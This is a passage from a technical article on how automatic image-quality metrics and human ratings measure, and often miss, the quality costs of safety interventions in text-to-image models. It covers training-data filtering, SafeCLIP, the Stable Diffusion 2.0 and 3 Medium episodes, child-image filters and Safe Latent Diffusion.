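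The contest scores also aren't comparable across contests, because voters on the photography site judged how well each picture suited its contest's theme. The researchers who first collected the votes found that contests with negative themes, such as fear, tended to receive lower scores. The predictor learned from the scores without the themes, so its output may reflect a picture's mood as well as its quality, as Taylor and colleagues point out.

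Their audit then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for "high quality" in computer vision. Of these, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic or Egyptian work reached the threshold. Flat, figurative pictures also scored higher than photographs of objects such as armour and pottery, which may account for part of the gap.

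On 81,444 works from WikiArt, mostly Western paintings, median aesthetic scores by genre ranged from 5.97 for cityscapes to 4.94 for abstract paintings. Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, had a median of 7.09, and Picasso 5.51. These scores may well reflect what many people would hang at home, but they are harder to accept as a measure of image quality.

Of 14,112 portraits, 693 (about 5 percent) had an aesthetic score of at least 6.5, compared with 3 of 1,923 nude paintings. An intervention that makes a model put clothes on people could therefore raise the average score without improving any picture. This is only a hint, because the two genres also differ in painter, period and style. In the LAION web images, captions that mention women were disproportionately common among those scoring 6.5 or more, so a safety measure that reduced the number of women in a model's output might lower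 the score.

The aesthetic predictor also cannot distinguish a mistake from something the user requested. If a user asks for a boxer with a bleeding eyebrow and gets one with a clean eyebrow, the score depends only on how much the picture resembles ones that the raters liked.

### Pick-a-Pic

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app to collect preferences from people who wanted the images they were judging. Users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The researchers trained PickScore by fine-tuning a large version of CLIP on 583,747 of these comparisons, and held out 500 prompts, each from a different user, for testing.

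A scorer earned one point for predicting the user's answer and half a point if only the user or only the scorer called a tie. Under these rules, random guessing and the aesthetic predictor both got 56.8 percent. Unmodified CLIP got 60.8 percent, ImageReward 61.1 and PickScore 70.5. Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, got 68.0. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but they explain that the experts did not know what the user had in mind. PickScore was better than a stranger at guessing what a user would like, which reflects how much people's tastes vary as much as it reflects the model's ability.

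The researchers also compared whole systems by having experts rank images from nine of them (three generators, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9) for 100 COCO captions. They then calculated how often each system won according to the experts and according to each score. The correlation with the experts was 0.917 for PickScore and −0.900 for FID, so FID ranked the systems almost in reverse order.

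Kirstain and colleagues suspect that the −0.900 correlation cited by Podell and colleagues comes from guidance, because higher guidance scales tend to please people but worsen FID against COCO. A careful safety comparison keeps the scale fixed, so the correlation doesn't predict that FID will contradict human preference for an edited model.

They had better data for the scores that don't need reference images: 14,000 real user choices covering 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale. They converted both the users' choices and each score's predicted choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The correlation with the Elo ratings from users' choices was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for the first version of HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for unmodified CLIP. PickScore had an advantage because its training data came from the same app.

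### HEIM

In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, the paper that introduced the HEIM benchmark, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) compared each automatic score with the human rating it is supposed to stand for. Crowdworkers rated images from 26 models on a separate 1-to-5 scale for each quality, with at least five people per image and at least 100 images per quality.

| Automatic score | Question put to people | Correlation |
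|---|---|---|
| FID | Does it look like a real photo or an AI-generated one? | 0.59 |
| CLIPScore | How well does the image match the description? | 0.42 |
| Aesthetic predictor | How aesthetically pleasing is the image? | 0.39 |

Squaring the correlations suggests that FID accounts for roughly 35 percent of the variation in human ratings, CLIPScore for 18 percent and the aesthetic predictor for 15 percent. Lee and colleagues call the agreement weak overall.

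Of the three metrics, FID matched human judgement best in HEIM, but in Pick-a-Pic its ranking was nearly the reverse of the human one. The two results are compatible because HEIM's raters judged how closely images resembled photographs, with each model at its default settings, while Pick-a-Pic's experts chose the images they preferred.

### HPSv3 and its successor

HEIM covered models available in July 2023, and preference models have improved a good deal since. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.17 million comparisons, many with 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and trained a vision-language model on them instead of adjusting CLIP. They compared it with older scores on held-out pairs and on a ranking of eleven generators. They measured agreement on the ranking with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

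| Score | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPSv3's own test pairs | Ranking of generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8% | 48.6% | 0.30 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8% | 59.9% | 0.76 |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8% | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8% | 76.9% | 0.94 |

The aesthetic predictor looks poor at comparing pairs of images but respectable at ranking generators. This is possible because averaging over many prompts reduces random errors. If two generators' scores differ by 0.1 on average, and the gap on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1, the better generator scores higher on only 54 percent of prompts. Over 12,000 prompts, the size of Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.009, so the ranking is almost certain to be right. However, averaging does not correct a consistent preference for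 features unrelated to quality.

The models were also fairly easy to rank. HPSv3's average scores ranged from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, a much newer model, and a safety edit would normally change a model's score far less than that. The test also favoured the aesthetic predictor somewhat, because Ma and colleagues had used it to select the real photographs in their dataset.

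*HPSv3++* (2026) argues that HPSv3 judges images from newer generators poorly because it learned mostly from older ones. For the new training data, annotators compared pairs of images from one recent generator, Qwen-Image, judging fit to the prompt and aesthetic quality separately. HPSv3++ agrees with people on 86.7 percent of HPSv3's test pairs, up from 76.9 percent. On its own test pairs, it agrees with them 88.1 percent of the time on fit to the prompt and 79.1 percent on aesthetics.

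Those last two figures probably overestimate agreement with people. After annotation, the developers removed from the test every label that both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model contradicted. This cut the prompt-fit pairs from 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000, so HPSv3 matched at most 66 percent of the original prompt-fit labels and 71 percent of the aesthetic ones. Some of the removed labels were surely mistakes, but in other cases people may have seen something that the models failed to detect.

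General vision-language models are not clearly better judges. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B to choose between images directly, and it agreed with people on 64.1 percent of pairs in MMRB2, a recent benchmark. The best automatic judges now agree with people on somewhere between two thirds and seven eighths of pairs, depending on how researchers choose the test pairs. A judge's choice on a single pair is weak evidence, but the average over thousands of pairs can be reliable if the errors don't all lean one way.

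### Attractive, cheerful and polished pictures

Several experiments show that the metrics' errors are systematically biased. None of them tested images altered for safety, so their relevance here depends on whether safety interventions are likely to cause the kinds of changes they tested.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 people sets of four portraits, supposedly all made by AI, though two in each set were real photographs. Participants ranked the portraits by either image quality or aesthetic preference, then rated how attractive each face was. Between the two real photographs, which should be about equally realistic, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions mentioned only quality. The tendency was stronger when the instructions mentioned aesthetics.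 Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the portraits, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit.

Preference models show the same pattern. Mannering and colleagues used an editing model to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 portraits, then correlated the strength of each edit with the change in score. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), possibly because the instructions to ImageReward's annotators did not mention personal preference.

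*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) argues that audits of this general kind had not separated the effect of an attribute from other differences in the image. It concludes that scorers respond to fidelity. Mannering and colleagues' edits partly meet this objection, but an edit that makes a face more "attractive" may also smooth the skin or sharpen the features, and a scorer could be responding to those changes.

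Preference models' bias towards sexualised images matters more for safety than their bias towards pretty faces. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising images for preference models makes the images more sexualised, and *Fidelity Preference* cites an audit in which PickScore raised the rate of explicit images by 19 percent for women. A safety measure that makes a model's images of women less sexualised could therefore lower their PickScore even when it works as intended.

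Mood can push a score in the other direction. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated pictures of happy people, edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, and used each scorer to pick the version that better fitted a prompt naming the negative emotion. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (image-text matching, no preference training) | 96% | 79% | 95% |
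| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3, the most accurate of these preference models on ordinary pairs, usually scored the happy face higher even though the prompt had not asked for one. BLIP's results show that the emotions were recognisable. If safety guidance against "violence" also relaxes an angry or frightened face, HPSv3 could give the image a higher score even though it no longer shows what the user requested.

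Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on visual polish. They rewrote 300 COCO captions to ask for flaws such as blur, poor lighting or clashing colours, then generated one image from each original caption and one from each altered prompt. A large vision-language model that agreed well with human raters judged which image better fitted the altered prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, plain CLIP scored 0.81 at identifying that image, PickScore 0.71 and HPSv3 0.385. CLIP does well here because blur and darkness change the whole picture, so the task doesn't require matching words to objects.

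The same was true of 2,928 real photographs whose makers had deliberately used effects such as motion blur or film grain. HPSv3 scored clean generated versions an average of 5.9 points higher than the photographs, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt described the effect. A gritty ringside photograph of the medic and the boxer is the sort of picture HPSv3 would score too low. If a safety intervention replaced it with a bright, tidy one, HPSv3 would probably rise and CLIPScore might fall slightly, and a paper that reported only HPSv3 would present the change as a gain.

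## Filtering unsafe images out of the training data

Developers who filter their training data normally train only the filtered model, so they have no unfiltered version to compare it with. Training a large generator a second time just to measure the filter's effect on quality would be expensive. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a smaller scale in *No Safe Dose*, changing only the training images.

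### One generator, seven training sets

Friedrich and colleagues gathered 7.94 million captioned images from three public datasets. LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images under a safety policy, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2 percent) as unsafe, mostly for weapons or drugs, nudity, or violence. The researchers then trained the same generator, the 1.2-billion-parameter PRX, on seven versions of the data. One version left out every flagged image, two contained extra copies of the flagged images, and three used only a fraction of the collection.

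Quality was measured with FID, CLIPScore and ImageReward on 30,000 images that each model generated from COCO captions. For safety, each model generated 10,000 images from another set of prompts, 9,000 of them from prompts intended to elicit unsafe content, and LlavaGuard was used to count the unsafe images.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Unsafe outputs |
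|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million, filtered | 0% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million, as collected | 1.2% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million, with extra unsafe copies | 5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million, with extra unsafe copies | 9.6% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 26.3 | 0.260 | −1.215 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.8 | 0.261 | −1.208 | 26.2% |
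| 100,000 | 1.2% | 26.5 | 0.256 | −1.209 | 23.5% |

Filtering reduced the share of unsafe outputs by four percentage points and barely changed the quality scores. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues concluded that filtering is "effectively free". In the revised version, they make the narrower and easier to defend claim that it did not measurably worsen FID, CLIPScore or ImageReward.

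The differences between the filtered model and the model trained on unfiltered data are small. If ImageReward's scores can be read according to its training formula, a gap of 0.035 means people would choose the unfiltered model's image about 50.9 percent of the time. The filtered model has the worst FID and ImageReward of the seven models, but this is hard to interpret because the paper gives one figure per model and no error range. Separate training runs can differ noticeably. Five copies of the filtered model, trained from different random starting points, had average rates of unsafe output ranging from 14.5 to 19.3 percent.

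### The model trained on 100,000 images

We can check whether these scores detect a loss of quality by looking at a model that should be worse. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, or 25.6 million images in all, counting repeats. The models with full-size datasets therefore went through their data about three times, while the model with the smallest dataset went through its 100,000 images 256 times and should have learned far less about the world.

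The model's scores on COCO captions looked normal. Its FID of 26.5 was better than all four full-size models', and its ImageReward was in the middle of the group. It ranked last only on CLIPScore, by 0.004.

Friedrich and colleagues also scored the images the models made from the 10,000 safety prompts. For these images, they added a kernel distance computed on DINO features.

| Training images | Unsafe share | DINO kernel distance | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
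|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 33.1 | 40.4 | 0.250 | −1.013 |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 36.4 | 40.3 | 0.251 | −1.006 |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 37.3 | 41.5 | 0.256 | −1.003 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 37.8 | 42.8 | 0.256 | −0.988 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 71.1 | 44.0 | 0.245 | −1.057 |

The smallest model's DINO distance is about twice that of the others, including the two models trained on 1 million images (34.0 and 37.5). The researchers interpret this as a loss of variety in what the model depicts. It also does worst on every other score in the table, though by much smaller margins.

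The team did not report the DINO distance for COCO captions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better network from the effect of harder prompts. But a kernel distance on Inception features, which the team computed for both sets of images, gives weak evidence that prompts matter. With COCO captions the smallest model had the best result of the seven (10.6, against 12.6 to 14.1 for the others), and with the safety prompts it had the worst (12.9, against 10.9 to 12.0). COCO captions describe common scenes, and a model trained on 100,000 varied pictures can perhaps draw most of them adequately.

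The training images may have made FID less informative too. All three datasets consist of images made by other generators, FLUX and Midjourney, whose polished pictures look unlike COCO's snapshots, so every model starts far from the reference. When the gap between the averages is large, a slight change in it can cancel a real loss of variety. In the earlier example with a single clutter feature, suppose one model has the right spread but its mean is 5 below the reference, for an FID of 25. A second model has lost a quarter of the spread (a standard deviation of 3 instead of 4), which adds 1. If the second model's mean is 4.9 below the reference, its mean term is 24.01 and its FID is 25.01, almost the same as the first model's.

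Friedrich and colleagues also computed FID against each model's own training images, which removes the style gap. All seven models scored between 4.6 and 4.9, and the smallest model scored 4.6. This version of FID measures how faithfully a model reproduces its training data, so it can't detect what the data lacks. If a filter removes every picture of a cut eyebrow, the reference set has none either, so being unable to draw one doesn't worsen the model's score.

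### Prompts close to what the filter removed

On the safety prompts, CLIPScore and ImageReward did change with the share of unsafe training images. Among the four full-size models, CLIPScore rose from 0.250 to 0.256 and ImageReward from −1.013 to −0.988 as that share went from zero to 9.6 percent. The filtered model scored lowest on both.

The most likely explanation is that most of these prompts ask for unsafe images, and a model trained on more such images follows the prompts better. In that case, the lower scores show that the filter worked and are not a quality cost. Few of the COCO captions describe anything close to what the filter removed, so scores on them could miss a real quality cost.

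A fair test needs a third kind of prompt, harmless but close to the filtered material, such as surgery, boxing, swimwear, life drawing or a soldier cleaning a rifle. The safety prompts include 1,000 harmless ones, but the researchers report quality scores only for all 10,000 together. So we can't tell from this experiment how well the filtered model would draw our medic and boxer.

### How much the filter removed

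Removing only 1.2 percent of the images would be expected to have a small effect. Developers often filter more heavily, and the revised version of *No Safe Dose* includes a stricter filter that kept only images rated safe by LlavaGuard and three other safety classifiers. It removed a further 1.15 million images, or 14.7 percent of those that had passed the first filter, and lowered the rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6 to 13.6 percent.

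Of the newly removed images, 93 percent were flagged by only one of the three additional classifiers. Some of those flags were surely right, but I would also expect to find the medical photographs and contact sports among these images. Quality scores for the strictly filtered model would therefore be more interesting than those for the lightly filtered one, but Friedrich and colleagues don't report any.

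They also trained a model on 1.5 million real web photographs, after removing the ones LlavaGuard flagged. It produced unsafe images more often than the model trained on filtered synthetic pictures (23.1 against 16.6 percent), and again the paper gives no quality scores. The missing scores matter because filtering may affect the two models differently. The synthetic images came from generators that could already draw people, so a model trained on them gets millions of clean, well-posed bodies, and losing 1.2 percent of the collection may do little harm to its anatomy. A model trained on web photographs could depend more on the pictures that a nudity filter removes.

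No person rated any of the images. The conclusion about quality rests on automatic scores alone, so it has the same weaknesses they have.

### A safer text encoder

A second intervention in *No Safe Dose* had a larger effect on the scores. The researchers replaced PRX's text encoder with CLIP, and then with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content. With filtered training data, 9.6 percent of outputs were unsafe with SafeCLIP, compared with 14.7 percent with ordinary CLIP.

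| Text encoder (filtered data) | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (original) | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| CLIP | 29.2 | 0.258 | −1.492 |
| SafeCLIP | 29.0 | 0.252 | −1.480 |

Friedrich and colleagues describe CLIP and SafeCLIP as nearly identical in quality, and the two do score about the same on FID and ImageReward. But CLIPScore was 0.006 lower with SafeCLIP, and 0.007 lower when the team repeated the comparison on unfiltered data. Both drops are larger than the range of CLIPScores across the seven training sets. The prompts were COCO captions, so refusing to draw unsafe things can't explain much of the drop. SafeCLIP may have made the model follow ordinary captions slightly less well, although a small change in style could also have lowered the score.

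ImageReward fell much further, by about 0.27, when the researchers replaced the original encoder with either version of CLIP. By the preference formula, people would choose the original model's images about 57 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in style rather than lower quality, because FID and CLIPScore stayed stable. They thus put FID and CLIPScore above ImageReward, even though ImageReward has the most support of the three from HEIM and Pick-a-Pic as a measure of preferences. A few hundred human comparisons would have settled the question.

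### How averages hide rare failures

Filtering the training data probably has little effect on a model's images for most prompts but badly damages them for a few, and this kind of damage is hard to see in an average.

Suppose a model's images have an average raw CLIPScore of 0.310. After filtering, 1 percent of prompts produce badly damaged images that score only 0.210, and the other 99 percent are unchanged. The new average is

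$$0.99 \times 0.310 + 0.01 \times 0.210 = 0.309$$

The average has fallen by 0.001. A fall of 0.100 is severe, more than twice the effect of leaving the boxer out of the picture in the earlier example. A paper that rounds to two decimals would report 0.31 both times. Lowering every image's score by 0.001, a change nobody could see, would produce the same fall in the average.

Sampling error isn't the main obstacle. Suppose that two images a model makes for the same caption typically differ enough to give a standard deviation of 0.03. Over 30,000 captions, the standard error of the difference between two models' averages is then

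$$\frac{0.03 \times \sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{30{,}000}} \approx 0.00024$$

so a fall of 0.001 is about four standard errors and should be detectable. The trouble is that models also differ for reasons unrelated to safety. In *No Safe Dose*, the six models trained on at least a million images all have CLIPScores of 0.260 or 0.261. A difference of 0.001 there is ordinary variation between models, and ruining 1 percent of prompts would look just like it.

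Looking for the captions with the largest falls doesn't work either if the evaluator makes only one image per caption. With the same numbers, the difference between two images from two equally good models has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so roughly 1 percent of captions would show a fall of 0.100 or more by chance, as many as the filter had really ruined. Making 16 images per caption reduces the standard deviation to about 0.011, which makes the ruined captions easy to identify. Testing 300 prompts of the kind likely to fail would also work, and would take far fewer than 30,000 images.

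This assumes that the test includes prompts the model fails on, and that CLIPScore falls when it fails. If no COCO caption describes a person lying down, a model that can't draw one won't get a lower average score. CLIPScore may also fall only slightly when an image is wrong, because a picture of a three-armed woman on grass still contains a woman and grass. If the score for such an image fell by 0.010 instead of 0.100, the average would fall by 0.0001.

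Users would notice, however, because someone who makes 20 varied images a day would get a ruined one about every five days, and a fashion illustrator might get them throughout the day.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

The best-known complaints about filtered training data concern Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022. The company had removed adult images with a detector made by LAION, the organisation that collected the training data. The detector estimates the probability that an image is unsafe, and Stability AI removed images that scored above 0.1, a threshold it describes as conservative. If these estimates were accurate, nine in ten of the images just above the threshold would be harmless.

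According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to choose between a model that could depict children and one that could make pornography, because allowing both would be disastrous. Some users called this censorship. The Decoder reported that a moderator of an online community for adult AI images compared such models to a paintbrush, because nobody restricts what people paint with one. Mostaque replied that users could train the model further on adult images themselves.

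Other complaints were about quality, particularly that the new model drew people badly. Within two weeks, Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data. The company had since made the filter less aggressive, to reduce false positives, and trained the model further. It said the new version was better at anatomy and hands. According to the training notes for version 2.1, the company trained for 55,000 more steps with the old threshold of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98, which removes only images that the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe.

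The published scores did not reveal this problem, which Stability AI learned about from its users. The company had plotted FID against CLIPScore on 10,000 COCO captions at a range of guidance scales, and its newer checkpoints scored better. Neither score specifically measures the quality of hands or limbs.

Nobody isolated the filter as the cause of the bad anatomy in version 2.0, or the relaxed filter as the cause of the improvement in version 2.1. Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch and gave it a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, at the same time as it filtered the data. Fortune reported that the encoder, not the filtering, explained why the model had stopped imitating particular artists and had become worse at celebrities. The encoder could also have caused some of the trouble with people. The improvement in version 2.1 is better evidence about the filter because the encoder stayed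 the same, but the model also had 210,000 more training steps. To separate the effect of the relaxed filter from that of the extra training, Stability AI would have needed to train version 2.0 for the same number of additional steps with the old filter.

Later comparisons between models don't settle the question either. In the SDXL study, users chose version 2.1 slightly less often than version 1.5, and HPSv3 gave version 2.0 the lowest average of the eleven generators it ranked. Both results fit the complaints, but the models differ in more than the filtering of their training data.

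### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

A similar episode followed the release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Users posted pictures of people lying on grass with twisted torsos and limbs that merged or ended in the wrong place, and many blamed the removal of nude images from the training data. Stability AI reported in its paper on the Stable Diffusion 3 family that it had filtered out sexually explicit images before training. When it released version 3.5 later that year, it conceded that Medium had not met the company's standards or users' expectations.

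The research paper did have human raters compare the new model's images with those from competing systems. But they rated the largest model in the family, which has 8 billion parameters, while Medium has 2 billion. The larger model's strong result was a poor guide to how Medium would draw a person lying down.

The evidence against the filter is weaker for Medium than for version 2.0. Stability AI did not release a version of Medium trained on unfiltered data, and the model's small size or some other part of its training could have caused the failures. The filter may explain why the model fails on people lying down, since a filter against nudity would probably remove many pictures of people in that posture, but this is a guess because the public can't inspect the dataset.

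### Changes in who appears

Filtering the training data can change who appears in a model's images, even when every image looks fine. OpenAI reported such a case in 2022, the year it released the image generator DALL·E 2. It had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data, and models trained on the filtered data produced more men and fewer women.

OpenAI measured the effect of filtering by counting words in the captions before and after. The word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent, while "man" became only 6 percent less frequent. To explain the difference, OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

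To correct this, the company reweighted the remaining images in training. It trained a classifier to tell filtered data from unfiltered data, and gave more weight to the kinds of images the filter had made rarer. If a filter removed half of all beach photographs, for example, each remaining one would count about twice. Reweighting reduced the changes in the frequency of both words to about 1 percent.

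Standard metrics would be a poor way to find this problem. CLIPScore gives a picture of a male doctor and one of a female doctor about the same score for the prompt "a doctor". FID might rise or fall slightly, but that wouldn't show that the proportion of women had changed. Counting caption words takes very little compute and doesn't require a trained model, but it only covers words that someone thinks to count.

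In an earlier project, OpenAI removed all pictures of people from the training data for a version of GLIDE, a text-to-image model. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers then could not get the model to produce people, whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

### Filtering out children

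Creţu and colleagues studied a less drastic filter, which removes pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content. Child safety organisations recommend this so that a model can't combine the two. The researchers found that the filter gave limited protection, then measured what else it had changed. Their study is the most useful evidence in this section because it applied an automatic score and human judgement to the same filtered models.

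They trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture from scratch on CC3M, a collection of 2.3 million general web images, and on LAION-Face, a collection of 34.3 million images that contain a human face. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering. The filter used a vision-language model to detect children in the images, combined with a search of the captions for 556 listed words.

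The researchers wanted the filter to miss as few images of children as possible, so it also removed many images without children. It matched parts of words, so "brat" on its list also matched "celebration". In a hand-labelled sample of CC3M images with people in them, only 35 percent of the images it flagged contained a child. Overall, it removed 27.2 percent of CC3M and 26.7 percent of LAION-Face, more than twenty times the share that LlavaGuard removed in *No Safe Dose*.

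Creţu and colleagues first looked for side effects with CMMD, the proposed replacement for FID that uses CLIP features and gives lower values for better results. They computed it on four sets of captions and photographs.

| Test photographs | CC3M model, unfiltered | CC3M model, filtered | LAION-Face model, unfiltered | LAION-Face model, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.572 | 1.587 | 1.474 | 1.488 |
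| COCO, with faces | 1.809 | 1.859 | 1.636 | 1.631 |
| CC3M | 1.183 | 1.221 | 1.199 | 1.190 |
| CC3M, with faces | 1.395 | 1.466 | 1.210 | 1.206 |

Only two of the eight differences were statistically significant, both for the CC3M model on CC3M photographs, where the distance grew by 3 and 5 percent. On COCO, the usual benchmark, the distance did not change significantly for either model. The filtered LAION-Face model scored slightly better on three of the four sets.

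The researchers trained several unfiltered models on each collection, which let them estimate how much CMMD varies between training runs. Few papers on safety interventions do this. But with only three or four such runs and one filtered model, the test could miss a moderate effect. The rise from 1.809 to 1.859 on COCO's faces wasn't significant, even though it was about three times the standard deviation between runs.

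They then chose three prompts that seemed likely to suffer, "playground", "mother" and "woman", and generated 50 images for each prompt with each model. At least three people rated every image. The raters gave their confidence, from −3 to 3, that it showed the right thing. For "mother" and "woman", they also estimated the age of the oldest person and said whether the image looked like a photograph or a stylised depiction such as a painting. The table shows the difference filtering made. The researchers adjusted the confidence and age figures, but not the odds, for how realistic, creepy and well made the raters found each image.

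| Effect of filtering | CC3M model | LAION-Face model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that "playground" shows a playground | −0.35 (not significant) | −2.28 |
| Age of the person in "mother" | +12.5 years | +8.8 years |
| Odds that "mother" looks stylised | 2.4 times (not significant) | 3.7 times |
| Odds that "woman" looks stylised | 0.9 times (not significant) | 2.2 times |

The LAION-Face model largely lost the ability to draw a playground, even though its CMMD did not change significantly on any test set. The CC3M model, whose CMMD worsened significantly on two sets, could still draw playgrounds about as well as before. An evaluator relying on CMMD to identify which model had lost this ability would have picked the wrong one.

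Creţu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. Every LAION-Face image contains a face, and most faces at a playground are children's, so the filter removed nearly all the playground images. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, so enough images of empty playgrounds remained.

The shift toward older mothers is a subtler loss. A picture of a 50-year-old woman is still a correct picture of a mother, so CLIPScore would probably fall little. After filtering, raters of the CC3M model's images were more confident that "mother" images showed an adult woman, perhaps because fewer children appeared in them. By a strict reading of the prompt, adherence improved, but someone illustrating an article about newborn babies would get a woman who looks more like a grandmother.

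Filters that wrongly flagged far fewer images did not reliably remove these side effects. For LAION-Face, the people generated for "mother" no longer looked significantly older and the images for "woman" no longer became more stylised, but playgrounds were still much harder to generate. For CC3M, mothers still looked 13.6 years older than in the unfiltered model, and playgrounds became significantly rarer, which had not happened with the cruder filter.

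These models were small and made 256-by-256-pixel images, and the study used CMMD rather than FID. Creţu and colleagues expect larger training sets to reduce the loss of whole concepts, such as playgrounds, because more examples would survive the filter. They don't expect larger sets to fix the changes in how people look. If a filter removes young mothers more often than older ones, the remaining pictures are skewed however many there are.

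## Safe Latent Diffusion: automatic scores and human raters on the same intervention

Developers have to train a second model to measure how a training filter affects image quality. Safety guidance is much easier to test, because anyone can switch it off and run the same model again on the same prompt. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version and evaluated it with FID, a CLIP score and paid raters. FID and the raters gave conflicting results.

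### How the steering works

The simple form of safety guidance steers away from the unwanted content everywhere in the image. Safe Latent Diffusion does so only in some places. A half-finished image is a grid of numbers, and each number has the same three noise estimates as before ($\epsilon_\varnothing$ without a prompt, $\epsilon_c$ with the user's prompt, $\epsilon_u$ with a list of unwanted content). Schramowski and colleagues' list has 20 entries, including violence, suffering, nudity, blood and weapons. For each number, the program then computes

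$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\ s_u\,|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u|) & \text{if } \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ determines where the steering acts. Where $\mu$ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance. Elsewhere the safety scale $s_u$ sets the strength, up to a ceiling of 1. (The paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes a factor clipped at 1, which requires a minimum.)

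For example, suppose one number has $\epsilon_\varnothing = 0.10$, $\epsilon_c = 0.14$ and $\epsilon_u = 0.20$, with a guidance scale of 7.5, a threshold of 0.01 and a safety scale of 1,000. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. With safety steering, the difference 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.06 is below the threshold, so the steering acts at full strength and $\gamma$ is 0.10. The result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.10) = −0.35. If $\epsilon_u$ were 0.11, the difference would be 0.03, which is above the threshold, and the result would stay at 0.40.

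Schramowski and colleagues added two refinements. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, the program leaves the image alone so that its overall composition can form. Momentum then strengthens any push that keeps going in the same direction:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

Here $\nu$ is a running average of past pushes that starts accumulating during the warm-up. If the first term is the same at every step, $\gamma_t$ approaches that term divided by $1 - s_m$, which is twice the term when $s_m = 0.5$.

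Safe Latent Diffusion proposes four settings. It tests them by generating ten images for each of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content, and counting the inappropriate images with two classifiers.

| Setting | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Safety scale $s_u$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | Inappropriate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | – | – | – | 39% |
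| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters, so it would probably clean up our boxer's eyebrow. Suppressing severe injuries takes a stronger setting. For nudity, the researchers found that the medium setting produced a bikini, while the strong and max settings produced something closer to a dress.

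### FID got worse and the raters didn't mind

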